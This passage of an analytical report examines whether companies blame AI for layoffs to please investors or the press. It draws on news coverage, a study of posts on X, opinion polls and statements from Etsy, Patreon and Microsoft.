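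Researchers could test Diamandis's claim by giving professional investors the same company accounts and the same news of 1,000 job cuts, but telling some that the reason was AI, some that it was over-hiring, and some that it was weak demand. If the investors who were told about AI didn't value the company more highly than the others did, raising the share price would be a poor reason to blame AI. Researchers could run the same test with newspaper readers, asking how much they trusted the company and whether they would buy from it.

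### The press and social media

Kratsios talked about the press, not investors, and the business press became more comfortable with the subject of AI layoffs in 2025. In November, Colvin (2025) wrote in Fortune that the latest layoffs reflected a change in what big companies considered acceptable, "even virtuous", to say publicly about replacing people with AI. An executive who read that could have concluded that AI was a safe explanation for layoffs.

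News coverage was often more sceptical. As early as July 2025, the Associated Press reported that companies were trying to signal their efficiency to Wall Street, in a story Fortune published as *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* (O'Brien, 2025). CBS News quoted Ben May of the research firm Oxford Economics, who suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" instead of admitting to over-hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the data company Revelio Labs, told CBS News that AI was "a little bit of a front and an excuse".

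By June 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer was reporting analysts' view that Wall Street's enthusiasm for AI had given companies a smoke screen for layoffs. Mark Mahaney, who covers internet companies at the investment bank Evercore, called AI "a nice excuse" and said that some of the companies using it may have over-hired or been losing customers to rivals. A company that blamed AI for layoffs that summer could expect at least some reporters to question whether that was the real reason.

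Sceptical coverage of a layoff blamed on AI may still be better for a company than coverage of an admission that its customers are leaving, because it leaves open the possibility that the company is at the forefront of technology. To test this, a researcher would need to compare the tone of articles about similar layoffs with different stated reasons. A handful of sceptical articles isn't enough, especially since reporters who write about AI washing naturally look for people who believe it happens.

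A study of posts on X seems at first to show that optimism about AI wins more attention. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) compared posts that stressed productivity and opportunity, which it calls "capital" discourse, with posts about job losses, which it calls "labour" discourse. Each post's score was its likes plus twice its reposts plus one and a half times its quotations. In the largest of three comparisons, covering 763 posts, the average capital post scored 4.2 times as high as the average labour post.

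The result depends heavily on how Bose collected the posts. A search for phrases such as "AI productivity gains" and "laid off because of AI" found 392 posts and no significant difference between the two kinds. When Bose instead chose ten well-known accounts for each side and collected 96 of their posts, capital posts scored 3.1 times as high. An attempt to repeat the finding on Reddit failed.

The 96 posts may come from only a few people. Bose reports that the accounts behind the capital posts had an average of 6.75 million followers, and those behind the labour posts 725,000. If these are averages across posts, the follower counts listed for each account imply that at least four-fifths of the capital posts came from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and all the labour posts came from the technology writer Trung Phan. The comparison would then reflect those two men more than capital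 and labour in general.

Bose tried to adjust for audience size by dividing each score by the logarithm of the account's follower count, reasoning that large accounts get fewer reactions per follower. The capital accounts had more than nine times as many followers, but the adjustment only reduced the ratio of capital to labour scores from 3.1 to 2.7. Dividing by the follower count itself would have given the labour posts scores about three times as high as the capital posts.

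The attention these posts received doesn't show approval either. Capital posts in the smaller sample drew an average of 485 replies, compared with 21 for labour posts, but some of those replies were probably angry. The study also compares general messages about AI, not layoffs with different explanations, so it is almost no evidence for Kratsios's claim.

### What the public thinks of AI and jobs

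Opinion polls suggest that blaming AI for layoffs would be unpopular with the public. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,287 American adults on August 12–14, 2026, a few days after Kratsios's remark became news. Sixty-one percent said AI would ultimately mean fewer economic opportunities for most people, and 21 percent said it would mean more. Axios reported this result along with a late-June Pew survey in which 73 percent of people under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades.

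In February, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that only 17 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for the country over the next decade, and 19 percent expected it to help the economy. Nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026). Block's shares jumped the same month, which suggests that investors judged the layoff very differently from the public.

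None of these polls asked what people thought of a company that blames AI for a layoff. People who expect AI to destroy jobs will probably dislike hearing that it has destroyed 1,000 more, but they will also find the explanation easy to believe. A company whose real problem is weak demand might accept some public dislike if people believe its explanation.

Blaming AI may also direct the public's anger away from the employer. A company that says "AI has changed our industry" makes the layoff sound like something that happened to it, whereas saying "We hired too many people" would admit a mistake by management. Garekar linked public anger over AI layoffs to signs that residents near Philadelphia had put up against data centres. Most employers that blame AI for job cuts don't build data centres, so technology companies may be receiving much of the anger over other companies' layoffs. That would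 help explain why people who run or invest in AI companies have been so eager to expose AI washing.

### Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft

The strongest evidence against Kratsios's claim about motives is that several companies had begun to deny that AI was replacing their workers. Axios reviewed recent layoff announcements on August 20 and found that executives who once boasted about how many workers AI could replace had become more careful. If blaming AI still made a layoff look better, companies that could easily have blamed it should have done so.

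Microsoft could have blamed AI in July, when it cut about 4,800 jobs while investing heavily in the technology, but its chief people officer, Amy Coleman, said the roles were "not being replaced by AI". Betz (2026), in *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*, reported her statement on July 6, a month before Kratsios's remark. Jack Conte, chief executive of Patreon, a website where people pay artists and writers, said its 20 percent staff cut wasn't based on a belief that AI could replace people.

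Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said that neither AI nor cost-cutting was the reason for dismissing 12 percent of the staff, according to Human Resources Director's *Not AI-driven* (2026). In an August 5 letter to employees, she said Etsy had redesigned its jobs and assessed people against the new requirements, according to Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026). Most of the roughly 220 cuts were in product development and engineering, where Etsy could easily have claimed that AI now wrote the code.

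All three companies still mentioned AI. Coleman said that it was changing how people work, Conte that it had "fundamentally transformed" how Patreon operates, and Goyal that it was changing the skills Etsy needs. The companies presented themselves as modern without saying that software had taken anyone's job. They also didn't blame weak demand, the explanation that the person quoted in Fortune wanted to avoid. Their statements suggest that companies still wanted to be associated with AI, but that "AI is changing our work" had become a safer message than "AI replaced these people".

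The denials don't show what caused the cuts. Microsoft denied that AI had replaced the workers it cut, but it could still have cut jobs to help pay for its AI investments. If companies were now choosing their words to avoid a backlash, their denials would be as unreliable as the earlier boasts. Kratsios would then be right that companies choose explanations for how they sound, but his claim that they favor blaming AI would be out of date.

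Three companies are also a small group, and Axios chose them to illustrate a change. According to Quasa, employers announced 33,429 job cuts in July, the month of Microsoft's denial, and attributed 10,970 of them, about a third, to AI. This suggests that many employers still thought the explanation acceptable, though they may have given it because it was true.

### Whether the explanation had stopped working by August

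Kratsios's claim that companies "now" like to blame AI fits the winter of 2025–26 better than August 2026. In November Colvin thought such talk was becoming respectable, in January someone preferred it to admitting that demand was falling, and in February Block's shares jumped. By May, CNBC's figures had cast doubt on the benefit to shareholders. On June 30, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) described technology leaders softening their predictions of job losses amid "a surge in AI hate from consumers".

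Most of the layoffs Kratsios could have had in mind came before this change was complete. Block announced its cuts in February and Coinbase in May. A company could have blamed AI because that worked at the time, even if it would have given a different explanation by August.

Some executives may also have talked less about AI layoffs because they had changed their minds. In January 2025, about 46 percent of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon thought investment in AI would lead to large job cuts. By May 2026, 20 percent did, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. David Autor, an economist at MIT, suggested that executives may have softened their talk because they noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected and realised that it is bad business to say your product will wreck the economy.

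The lull from August to October in job cuts attributed to AI could be due to a backlash or to chance.

### Pleasing investors at the public's expense

Axios noted that investors want proof that spending on AI is paying off, while employees don't want to hear that their leaders are thinking of replacing them. Andy Challenger warned that a reputation for working hard to replace employees with software can "taint a company". In June, Alex Karp had given a similar warning about voters.

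Companies can't easily give each audience a different explanation for layoffs, because reporters and employees listen to investor calls and messages from staff meetings leak. A chief executive must therefore decide whose reaction matters most. The communications advisers Axios interviewed recommended giving everyone the same account and not presenting a layoff as a triumph for AI.

The financial gain from pleasing investors can exceed the cost of a bad reputation. In the invented example, a company worth $10 billion that hides weak demand behind AI avoids losing $450 million in market value. If a bad reputation then forced it to pay each of 2,000 new employees $10,000 a year more, that would cost $20 million a year. The share price benefit may last only until the next results, but an executive who owns many shares will notice it at once. The damage to recruitment is slow and hard to measure.

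A company that depends on public goodwill risks more by blaming AI. Etsy relies on people who sell handmade goods, and many of its customers choose it because they want something made by a person. Its spokesperson told Axios that leaders had to be specific about their reasons "if you don't want to be perceived as just one of the many". This suggests another drawback, since blaming AI no longer makes a company look innovative when hundreds of others have done it.

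Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that technology leaders who warn of AI's dangers are also advertising its power. Their argument is a criticism of the industry and doesn't measure share prices, but it helps explain how a message can appeal to investors while making the public more hostile. They also describe booing at mentions of AI during graduation ceremonies by students, the group from which companies hire many of their future employees.

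For that reason Diamandis's version of the motive is more plausible than Kratsios's, although none of the share price studies confirms it. By August 2026 blaming AI seemed unlikely to win over the public, but a company might still hope that it would limit the damage with shareholders. Despite the public's hostility, Procter & Gamble and Allstate, which both depend on ordinary customers, cited AI in November among the reasons for their job cuts.
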